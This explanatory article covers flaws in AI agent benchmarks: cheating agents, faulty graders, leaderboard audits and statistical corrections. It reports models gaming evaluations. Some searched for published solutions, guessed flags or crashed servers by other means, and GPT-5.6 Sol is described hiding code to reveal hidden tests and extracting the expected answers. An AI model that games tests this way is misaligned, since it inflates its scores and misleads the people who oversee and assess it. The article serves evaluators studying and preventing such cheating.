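In CVE-Bench, the agent has to use a known vulnerability to cause a particular effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. Several models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, caused the effect by other means. GPT-4o, for example, overwhelmed a server with data. The grader correctly detected that the server was down, but the run was not evidence that the model could exploit the vulnerability.

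When stuck, agents also tried to guess flags on Cybench, usually by combining words from the task description. All 14 models that CAISI checked did this on at least one task, and some did it in most of their attempts. None of the guesses was right, so guessing did not affect these scores. CTF-ABACUS found one lucky guess among its 1,056 flags. Random flags of the kind described earlier make a correct guess almost impossible.

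Audits have found that many benchmark graders can be manipulated. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

### When the agent could have solved the task anyway

CAISI's figures, published in November 2025, cover older models, and later work found many more cheating attempts. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat on some of its flag-finding tasks, for example by searching for solutions online. AISI reviews its published results by hand to make sure that such attempts have not raised the scores.

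*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. The agents had web search tools, and in the baseline condition the instructions did not forbid cheating. The models passed 210 of 506 runs, and the researchers found signs of cheating in 78 of those passes (37.1%). Those 78 passes were 15.4% of all runs, about 50 times the share CAISI reported for the same benchmark.

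Newer models and better search tools probably explain part of the difference, but the definitions also differ. CAISI counted runs that succeeded because of cheating, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues marked a run as cheated if it contained any sign of cheating. A single search for the contest's name could be enough, even if it found nothing useful.

They concluded that cheating had inflated some scores by up to five times. GPT-5.4 was the extreme case, as only two of its ten passes were clean. In a second condition, the agents had instructions to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The table excludes Grok 4.20 from both totals because its second run was invalid.

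| | Passes, no rule | Clean passes, no rule | Passes, with the rule | Clean passes, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| All 21 models | 205 | 130 | 204 | 174 |

The rule removed more than half of the cheated passes but left the total almost unchanged, so many of the models that looked up an answer could apparently have found it themselves. Eight of GPT-5.4's ten baseline passes were poor evidence of its ability, but counting only the other two would therefore underestimate it. Each model attempted each challenge once per condition, and the researchers estimate that chance alone can make two runs differ by about four challenges. The number of clean passes changed by more than that for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8.

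Neither the number of passes nor the number of clean passes, those achieved without copying, directly measures an agent's ability. Suppose an agent can solve 40 of 100 challenges unaided. It can also find published solutions to half of the 100, regardless of difficulty, and copies every solution it finds. It therefore copies 50 answers and solves 40% of the other 50, passing 70 challenges, 20 of them cleanly. Its unaided solve rate of 40% is lower than its 70% pass rate but higher than its 20% clean rate. The evaluator can get the right figure by rerunning the 50 copied challenges without access to the solutions.

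A run that shows no sign of cheating can still rely on a solution the model remembers. Kouremetis and colleagues checked for web searches and attempts to read the flag from the test environment. They did not test whether a model already knew the solution, and all 23 challenges come from contests held between 2022 and 2024.

### Reused challenges and live ones

Agents can't look up or remember the solution to a challenge that hasn't been published yet. For this reason, CTFusion, the system described earlier, let agents compete in live contests. Lee and colleagues tested three models in two agent systems, with up to three attempts at each challenge. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges in NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% of those in the five live contests.

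Memorised solutions could explain the gap, since the old challenges date from 2017 to 2023 and many have public write-ups. But the live contests may also have been harder. CTFtime, which tracks these competitions, gives each one a weight based on participation, results and votes, and players use it as a rough guide to difficulty. The mean weight was 39.64 for the live contests and 31.64 for the old ones. Two of the live contests, UIUCTF and SekaiCTF, account for the higher mean. The other three had weights of about 25, so comparing only those with the old challenges would make greater difficulty a less likely explanation for the gap.

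The agent systems may also suit the old benchmark better, because some of their developers helped build it. Lee and colleagues could not repeat the live runs often enough to calculate confidence intervals, and they call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the percentages are out of date. The three models ranked in the same order on old and live challenges.

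Lee and colleagues also tried to stop the agents from relying on memory by telling them not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the assignment. In a test with two models, solves on the old challenges fell from 49 out of 360 to 35. The drop is small enough that chance may account for some of it. The instruction is also so broad that an agent obeying it literally would have to ignore everything it had learned about security, so a lower score doesn't prove that the lost solves came from memorised solutions.

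The evidence on looking up answers is stronger. With web search, one of the two agent systems improved from 12.59% to 24.07% on the old challenges, or about 62 more solves across the three models. The logs contained 71 attempts to use published answers, and in 63 the agent copied the flag itself, so copying could account for nearly all of the improvement. However, the prompts required the agent to begin with a web search, and an example plan included researching "techniques and solutions", so these runs don't show how often an agent would look for answers unprompted.

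### Real practitioners look things up too

Lee and colleagues gave their agent a search tool because human players use one. Players in real contests routinely look up vulnerability types, techniques and similar past challenges, and nobody considers that cheating. An evaluation that forbids all searching tests an agent under conditions that few security professionals work in, and may underestimate what the agent can do.

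This objection is convincing for general information but much weaker for a published answer to the exact task. A new target has no write-up, and a programmer fixing a bug can't consult next year's version of the code. Known vulnerabilities in real software fall in between. An attacker would use a public exploit, so an agent that finds and runs one is a realistic threat. But the agent has not shown that it can write an exploit, which matters when a vulnerability has no public one.

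Whether a lookup invalidates a pass therefore depends on which ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and its designers have to specify that. In CAISI's *Background*, the test is whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. That makes sense for judging a measurement, but it is unfair to the agents if the evaluator never stated the intent, because an agent that guesses the unwritten rule and obeys it will score lower than one that doesn't.

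CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that benchmark developers document what agents may use and which rules the instructions should contain. With its advice on enforcement, developers have four things to declare.

| What to declare | What CAISI does or suggests |
|---|---|
| Internet access | None for coding tasks; package installation and approved websites for security tasks |
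| Permitted material | On CVE-Bench, the agent may download the target's source code but may not look up exploits or further analysis of the vulnerability |
| The required method | On CVE-Bench, causing the effect without the specified vulnerability counts as a failure |
| Enforcement | CAISI suggests that evaluators review the records and discard runs with violations if these are rare, or have a model judge fail such runs automatically if they are common |

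CAISI's earlier CVE-Bench instructions limited agents to the information and files provided and forbade them to look up more details about the vulnerability. CAISI relaxed this rule because human researchers would normally download the source code. It had also been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned that other evaluators ran it without access only by reading their transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting. Such differences can affect scores substantially. According to CAISI, when Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, the performance of models with search tools fell by about 15%.

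*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) checks both whether an attack worked and whether it used the intended vulnerability. Its 898 tasks are based on real vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent receives an input that triggers the vulnerability and has to develop it into an attack that runs code without permission. Capturing a freshly generated flag shows that the attack worked. The run counts as a success only if a judge agent, after reading the whole record, also finds that the attack used the intended vulnerability rather than an easier one or a known public exploit.

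By this standard, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, with a limit of two hours per task. An agent that captures the flag through a different vulnerability fails, even though it has broken into the system. Those runs are relevant to assessing how dangerous a model is, so the number of captured flags is worth publishing alongside the number of successes.

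## How grader errors change scores and rankings

UTBoost's extra tests changed the ranking of coding agents on SWE-bench, and CTF-ABACUS's provenance labels changed that of six models on security challenges. A grader's true-positive rate, T, and false-positive rate, F, determine how far its errors move a score and whether they also change the ranking.

### The observed pass rate

Let p be an agent's true pass rate. Its observed pass rate, q, is the share of all its answers that the grader accepts, which is the denominator of the earlier precision formula:

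q = pT + (1 − p)F

For a fairly good grader, with T = 0.95 and F = 0.10, the formula gives:

| True pass rate | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| 30% | 28.5% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| 40% | 38.0% | 6.0% | 44.0% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 1.0% | 86.5% |

The weakest agent gains most because it gives the grader the most wrong answers to accept. The strongest agents give few wrong answers, so the grader's errors mostly reject right ones. The two effects cancel when p = F/(1 − T + F), here two-thirds. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same crossing point for model judges. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, a judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it. False positives therefore matter most on new benchmarks that agents can barely solve, and false negatives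 matter most on benchmarks that agents have nearly mastered.

The formula can be rewritten as q = F + (T − F)p, so if T and F are the same for both agents, the gap between their scores is (T − F) times the true gap. Here T − F is 0.85, so the agents with true rates of 30% and 40% appear 8.5 points apart. Their order stays the same as long as T exceeds F, but an evaluator needs nearly 50% more tasks to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence. A poor grader shrinks gaps much more. The model judge that Sun and colleagues tried on ScienceBoard had a T of 60% and an F of 24.8%, which would shrink a 10-point gap to 3.5 points.

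### When the errors differ between agents

Unequal error rates can reverse the agents' ranking. If F is 0.25 for the weaker agent only, that agent scores 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 46%, while the stronger agent still scores 44%. The ranking reverses once the weaker agent's F exceeds about 0.22.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact expression for this distortion. The error in one agent's score is

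b = (1 − p)F − p(1 − T)

which is the false passes minus the false failures, as a share of all answers. The error in a comparison is the difference between the two values of b. In the example, b is 16 points for the weaker agent and 4 for the stronger one. The difference of 12 points turns a true deficit of 10 into a lead of 2. A single accuracy figure for the grader can't reveal this, because it pools both agents' answers.

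Crayton's own test compared prompts instead of agents. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer checked for made-up claims. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had a high F1 of 0.916, but the share of sound responses it flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompt conditions. On 300 matched cases, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of made-up claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt according to the scorer, but the rise was only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, which could be chance.

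The range of false-positive rates is uncertain because the samples are small. The 33.3% rate is 7 of 21 responses, and the 2.6% rate is 1 of 38. A statistical test did not rule out that all six conditions had the same rate. The reference labels also came from another language model, so the study measures disagreement between two automatic methods. Still, the result on matched cases is direct evidence that the choice of scorer can change a comparison.

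*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which two LLM judges each reversed the ranking of two models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen and Gemma 4 31B scored it 11.5 points lower. Both judges could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, with a T − F of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers. Because the judges agreed, adding the second one would have made the wrong ranking look more reliable.

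### False passes over repeated attempts

If a benchmark counts a task as solved when any of k attempts passes, the chance of a false pass grows with k, as in XBOW's repeated attacks. On a task the agent can't solve, the probability of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − F)^k if the errors are independent. Even with F at 0.02, that probability is 64% for 50 attempts.

False positives can have a large effect on the score for a whole benchmark. If an agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60, and we ignore false negatives, false positives alone raise its expected score to about 41 after one attempt, 51 after 10 and 78 after 50.

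Independent errors are the worst case for this kind of score. An average F of 2% can come from very different patterns:

| Source of the false passes | Unsolvable tasks with a false pass after 1 attempt | After 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing | 2% | 64% |
| On one task in ten, a wrong answer has a 20% chance | 2% | 10% |
| On one task in 50, every wrong answer passes | 2% | 2% |

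A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so new false passes appear only if the agent changes its answer between attempts. With a model judge, they can also appear when the answer stays the same, because the judge can change its verdict.

Errors that recur on the same tasks don't build up over attempts, but they don't average out either. Running the benchmark 50 times and reporting the mean gives a narrow range around the wrong score. Because these errors recur, however, the evaluator can find the faulty tasks and repair them.

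When an agent must pass every attempt for a task to count as solved, false rejections accumulate instead of false passes. If grader errors are independent, repeated false passes will rarely make a failed task count as solved. But if the grader accepts each correct answer with probability 0.95, an agent that solves a task five times out of five passes all five checks only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A task on which the grader accepts every wrong answer still counts as solved, even if the agent fails every attempt.

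### Correcting a score for known errors

Solving the formula for p gives the correction

p = (q − F) / (T − F)

With T = 0.95 and F = 0.10, the correction turns an observed 44% back into 40%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges from the same relationship between true and observed rates. T must be larger than F, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states, and if they are equal, the formula divides by zero.

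Evaluators have to estimate T and F from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded, and this adds uncertainty to the result. Suppose the raw score of 44% comes from 500 tasks, and the calibration set contains 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The correction removes a bias of 4 points but widens the 95% confidence interval from about ±4.4 points to about ±6.9 points.

The interval widens because the formula divides every error in its inputs by T − F. Dividing by 0.85 changes the errors little, but dividing by 0.2 multiplies them by five. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, which passes 30% of answers, needs about 200 calibration examples for an interval less than 10 points wide, even with unlimited test data. They suggest using a small pilot sample to decide how many right and how many wrong answers to label, since the two kinds rarely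 contribute equally to the uncertainty.

When people have to grade answers anyway, adding an automated judge is worthwhile only if it makes the score more precise than their grades alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and can grade an unlimited number of them, must be more than about 85% accurate before the corrected score can be more precise. At 95% accuracy, the judge helps when the true rate of right answers is between roughly 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier benchmark for judges.

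The correction is least reliable when right answers are rare. With F = 0.10, an observed rate of 9% gives an impossible negative p. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. Its classifier decides whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper are similar, and in calibration it wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, an F of 3.2%. With so few errors, the true F could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so an observed rate of 5% could mean a true rate of zero or of more than 4%. The paper's confidence intervals include this uncertainty, but they are calculated as if T and F were constant across all 65,704 pairs.

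That assumption matters even more when evaluators use the correction to compare agents. If they apply the same T and F to every agent, the formula rescales the scores but can't change their order. In the earlier example, correcting both agents with F = 0.10 turns the weaker agent's false lead of 46% to 44% into 42.4% to 40%. Using the weaker agent's own F of 0.25 gives its correct score, 30%.

Fiedler's biology results show how badly a shared correction can go wrong:

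| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared T and F | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate T and F | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human grades adjusted with judge scores | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction roughly divides the raw gap by 0.38, the judge's T − F on Qwen's answers. This magnified an error that the correction could not detect, and the resulting interval was far from the true gap. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the judge was so poor on Gemma 3's answers that the interval was too wide to be useful.

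The last row uses prediction-powered inference. People grade a sample of each model's own answers, and the method then adjusts their average using the judge's average on all the answers. A poor judge gets little weight, so the estimate relies mostly on the human grades instead of becoming unstable. Here the method found the right winner but overstated its lead. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if the share of right answers differs between the sample and the full set, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction is not, provided T and F are the same in both.

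When two agents are nearly equal, an error too small to show up in the calibration set can still make one appear better. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, Fiedler found no clear difference in T − F between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

### A 13-point gap from episodes that nobody graded

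A harness can create unequal errors even when the same grading rule applies to every agent. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found an example on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard that reports agents' accuracy and cost. HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two sets of agent software: Tool-Calling, written for the benchmark, and the Generalist, meant to work on many benchmarks. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower for eight of the nine models. This gap could easily be read as evidence that general-purpose software makes agents less accurate.

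τ-bench calculates a score only when an episode formally ends. That happens if the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human agent, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually finished its work, sent one closing message and exited. The simulated customer seldom answered that message with the stop signal, so the grader never ran and HAL stored a score of zero. The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

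Liu graded the missing episodes from HAL's published records without running any agent again. The Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the overall gap. By the benchmark's own rule, the Generalist's T had been about 0.70 (30 divided by 43), while Tool-Calling's was close to 1. The missing grades also affected some models much more than others:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
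|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

Among these models, the Generalist overtook Tool-Calling only with Gemini 2.0 Flash. o4-mini also moved from 2 points behind GPT-4.1 to 11 points ahead when both used the Generalist. Complete grading reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings of the 27 runs with either software. Many of these individual reversals could be due to chance, because each model has only about 40 to 80 Generalist records, but the overall shift is much better supported.

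Most of the increase comes from tasks that only require reading the database, which the do-nothing agent described earlier would also pass. Tool-Calling benefits from the same lenient rule, so the comparison is fair, but neither score accurately measures success. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. In each of the 23 ungraded episodes that passed on those tasks, the agent had made the required change, so all 23 are clear false negatives.

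Liu's replay also matched the recorded verdict on 84% of the Generalist's graded episodes, compared with 97% of Tool-Calling's. In almost all the disagreements, the original grader had passed the episode and the replay failed it. This suggests that the corrected 43% is, if anything, too low.

### Three more errors that produced plausible numbers

The same audit found that HAL's cost column counted some model calls twice. The logging software recorded these calls once for an outer wrapper and again for the request inside it, and the harness added both. The cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 but actually cost $74.99. The error changed which agents looked like good value because it affected only some runs. Doubling every run's cost would have left the shape of a chart of accuracy against cost unchanged.

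A third error affected the records of agents' actions. To find the correct final database, τ-bench's grader replays the reference actions in the agent's environment, which adds them to the list of actions taken. HAL then saved that list as the agent's own. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these records, the agent had called no tools, yet the full reference solution appeared. A program that uses such records to trace how an agent reached its answer would attribute the grader's actions to the agent. The extra actions are sometimes in the middle of a record, so deleting the end doesn't always remove them.

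τ²-bench, the fourth case, lets users regrade saved runs with newer code, and Liu did this for three groups of tasks. For the banking tasks, the maintainers had announced the changes and warned that old and new scores were not comparable. The fixes moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. For the airline tasks, new criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks changed the verdict on 77 of 800 runs, in both directions, and swapped the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The release notes listed these fixes but did not warn that scores would stop being comparable.

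In telecom, the new code failed to recognise how four files had been recorded. It rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools, so many recorded actions had no effect. The program printed warnings for individual calls but still produced a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one from 99% to 17%. An independent contributor has proposed a fix, but the maintainers had not merged it by 3 November 2026.

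Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. The maintainers reproduced them and added warnings to the leaderboard within five weeks. The Generalist's airline scores now carry a note that they are lower bounds and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. The published numbers and records remain unchanged, and anyone who downloaded them before the warnings were added has the errors without the warnings.

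Each number looked normal on its own, and Liu found the errors only by recalculating scores from the underlying records. A leaderboard could expose most of them by publishing the share of episodes it graded, the grader's version and the source of each recorded action. Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because other benchmarks also tie grading to the end of an episode and revise their graders over time. The argument is reasonable, but evidence from two leaderboards doesn't show how common such errors are.

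### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Some scores depend on a decision that recalculation cannot settle. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

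| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

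Each of the three treatments depends on an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which the Cybench results described earlier give reason to doubt. Counting them as successes assumes it could have solved all of them. Discarding them assumes the remaining runs are representative, but it left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model at this level.

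The time horizon is also unusually sensitive to such choices. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate at different task lengths, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The longest tasks in METR's set take a person about a day, according to Transformer, so estimates of 71 or 270 hours come from extending the curve far beyond the data. Changing a few verdicts on long tasks can then change the estimate greatly.

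METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it also says readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

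### Multiplying errors across an evaluation

Evaluations with a simulated user have several sources of error at once, and Caban proposes a simple model of how they combine. It multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ measures how well the tasks represent the intended ability, V₂ how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. If the three are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the evaluation retains at most 42% of the valid signal. Caban calls this a conceptual bound and does not claim to have proved it.

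A version of the idea does hold for T and F. Suppose one stage passes right runs with probability T₁ and wrong ones with probability F₁, and a second stage judges only the output of the first, with rates T₂ and F₂. The combined T is T₁T₂ + (1 − T₁)F₂, and the combined F is F₁T₂ + (1 − F₁)F₂. Subtracting one from the other gives

T − F = (T₁ − F₁)(T₂ − F₂)

Two stages with values of 0.85 and 0.80 would therefore shrink a true difference between agents to 68% of its size, provided the second stage's errors depend only on the first stage's output and not on whether the run was actually correct.

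Caban's model assumes that failures at the three layers are independent, which is often false. Caban acknowledges that models from one company may share biases when they write the tasks, play the user and judge the result, and concludes that the true validity could then be below the bound. But overlapping failures can also put the true validity above the bound. If 20% of tasks are badly written and the grader errs on those same tasks and no others, 80% of tasks are unaffected, yet the upper bound would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

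The three numbers also measure different things. Caban defines V₁ using the distance between two task distributions, V₂ using the agreement between simulated and real outcomes, and V₃ using a statistic such as kappa. There is no general reason their product should be a share of valid signal.

The estimates for real benchmarks are weaker still. For τ-bench's retail tasks, Caban sets V₁ to 0.62 because a do-nothing agent scored 38%, but that score is from the airline tasks. The agent scored 6% on the retail tasks, which would make V₁ 0.94 by the same rule. For SWE-bench, Caban sets V₁ to 0.59 because better tests changed 41% of the places on a leaderboard. That percentage depends on how close the agents' scores are, so it is a poor measure of how many tasks are valid. Caban also attributes the 41% to SWE-bench Verified, but UTBoost reports it for SWE-bench Lite and gives 24% for Verified.

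V₃, which measures agreement between raters, has no value for any of the five configurations that Caban examined. Two are versions of τ-bench's retail tasks for different groups of users, and the others are OSWorld, SWE-bench and WebArena. V₃ doesn't apply to τ-bench, OSWorld or SWE-bench because they grade with fixed rules, which always give the same result for the same input. WebArena uses a model judge for some tasks, but nobody has published that judge's agreement with people. The model that uses V₃ therefore can't yet produce a total for any of the five configurations.

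Its most useful contribution may be drawing attention to V₂. Caban cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which real people replaced τ-bench's simulated customers. Changing the model that played the customer moved agents' success rates by up to 9 points. The simulations also matched real outcomes less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3% average error) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7%). A perfect grader would not detect these simulation errors, because it would correctly score conversations that real customers would not have had.

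## Testing a grader before trusting its scores

UTBoost, OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench and Liu's audit of HAL all found grader errors after the scores were public. Developers can find many such errors earlier by running the grader on submissions whose correct verdict they already know.

### Five control submissions

Evaluators write a control submission themselves, so they know whether the grader should accept it. Five kinds are especially useful.

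| Control submission | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Accept | The environment, the reference or the grader is broken |
| An empty submission | Reject | An agent can score by doing nothing |
| A decoy | Reject | The grader checks the form of the answer but not its content |
| A valid answer by another route | Accept | The grader insists on one wording or method |
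| A right answer with one deliberate error | Reject | The grader doesn't check the detail that matters |

In the web shop challenge, the reference solution is the real flag, `CTF{7c1e94b0d2fa}`, and the decoy is the fake flag on the help page, `CTF{b03d6e51}`. The valid variant can be the real flag followed by a line break, which is how many commands print it. The deliberate error is the real flag with its final `a` changed to `b`. Four possible graders would treat these controls as follows.

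| Grader | Real flag | Empty | Fake flag | Real flag and line break | One digit changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject (wrong) | Reject |
| Looks for the pattern `CTF{...}` | Accept | Reject | Accept (wrong) | Accept | Accept (wrong) |
| Looks for the submission inside the flag | Accept | Accept (wrong) | Reject | Reject (wrong) | Reject |
| Exact comparison after trimming spaces and line breaks | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |

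All four graders accept the real flag, so testing them with the reference solution alone would not separate the sound grader from the three faulty ones. One faulty grader looks for the submission inside the flag, but its author meant to look for the flag inside the submission. Most programming languages treat an empty string as part of every string, so this grader passes an agent that submits nothing.

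An agent can also find the correct flag through a different attack, such as the blind SQL injection described earlier. The grader should accept that flag, but a verifier that requires the whole flag to appear in one tool output will block it. Evaluators can test both the grader and the verifier by running the controls through the complete harness instead of calling the grader directly. This may also reveal runs that end without a grade, as many did on HAL.

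The web shop needs few controls because one rule grades every trial, but when each task has its own checking program, each program needs its own controls. Running an empty submission on every task takes almost no effort, and the average result is the score of an agent that does nothing, which was 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

### Scale AI's test with one wrong number

Software engineers call the last of these controls mutation testing: they deliberately change one detail and check whether the tests detect the change. In *Who Grades the Graders* (2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues applied the idea to office tasks such as writing financial memos. They work for Scale AI, which sells evaluation and training data to AI developers.

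Coding models had written 603 checking programs for such tasks, and all of them gave the reference answer a full score of 1.0. The researchers then took 38 tasks from fields including finance, law and engineering, and corrupted the most important number in each finished document. None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted document, and 25 still gave it 1.0. In the other 13 cases, part of the checker detected the wrong number, but the total score fell by only between 0.4% and 10.7%.

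The article doesn't explain how the 603 programs relate to the 38 checkers. The 603 could be the individual checks for those tasks, about 16 per task, or the 38 could be a subset of a larger collection.

The small drops come from averaging. If a document scores 1.0 before the change, the drop equals the combined weight of the checks that now fail. The checks that caught the change to the most important number therefore had at most 10.7% of the total weight, and in one case only 0.4%.

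Suppose a grader scores financial memos by averaging 20 equally weighted checks. A memo that reports a loss as a profit but is otherwise perfect fails one check and scores 95%. A memo with the right figures that fails two formatting checks scores 90%, so the grader ranks the useless memo above the usable one.

Shi and colleagues recommend adding hard pass/fail conditions for the core facts. If any of these fails, the score is zero. Otherwise, it is the average of the remaining checks. The memo with the wrong figure now gets 0%, and the memo with the formatting faults still gets about 90%.

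Turning an existing check into a hard condition could have changed the verdict in at most 13 of the 38 cases. In the other 25, the wrong number didn't affect any existing check, so the checker needed a new one.

Hard conditions also make false negatives more serious, because a correct document scores zero if even one condition wrongly rejects it. An important control for every hard condition is therefore a valid variant, which is a correct answer written in a different form. For instance, a memo that writes "$3.1 million" should pass if the reference value is "$3,100,000".

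Shi and colleagues criticise OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark, for being too strict. In one task, the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files. The grader makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scored 0 and two weaker ones scored 1. Shi and colleagues call this a ranking inversion, but the stronger model may have made a mistake on this task.

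The researchers also gave Scale's own model judge three identical copies of one output. The judge returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the checking program gave all three the same score. Evaluators who use a model judge should therefore submit each control several times.

Scoring the reference solution was a useful test of a judge. One judge gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the text-extraction software had left out the charts, yet it marked the items about those charts as correct. When the researchers added a model that could read images, the perfect memo scored 0.98. The judge could then also detect that an agent's chart showed a loss as a gain, and it gave that memo 0.35.

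Scale also reports that its checking programs agreed with its judge on 99.5% of the items the judge passed. This figure leaves out the items the judge failed, so it can't show whether any of the programs accept wrong work, which is the error that the corrupted documents exposed.

Scale has a commercial interest in showing that cheap automated checks are inadequate. The article also doesn't report how many of the 38 corrupted documents its recommended method catches. Still, the embarrassing result is about checks for Scale's own training tasks, and other developers can easily repeat the experiment.

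### Reviewing a sample of accepted runs

Control submissions reveal only the errors that evaluators thought to test for. To find others, people can review real runs that the grader accepted. If they choose the runs at random, they can also estimate how common such errors are.

Let *e* be the share of accepted runs that are wrong. The probability that *n* random accepted runs contain no wrong ones is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 5% and *n* = 60, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so a clean sample would be unlikely if 5% or more of the accepted runs were wrong. The upper 95% bound after a clean sample is the value of *e* for which the probability is exactly 5%:

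*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large samples this is close to 3/*n*.

| Accepted runs reviewed | Wrong runs found | Upper 95% bound on the share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

By the same formula, if the 38 checkers in Scale's result were a random sample of a larger set, at most about 8% of that set would fail a document with such an error.

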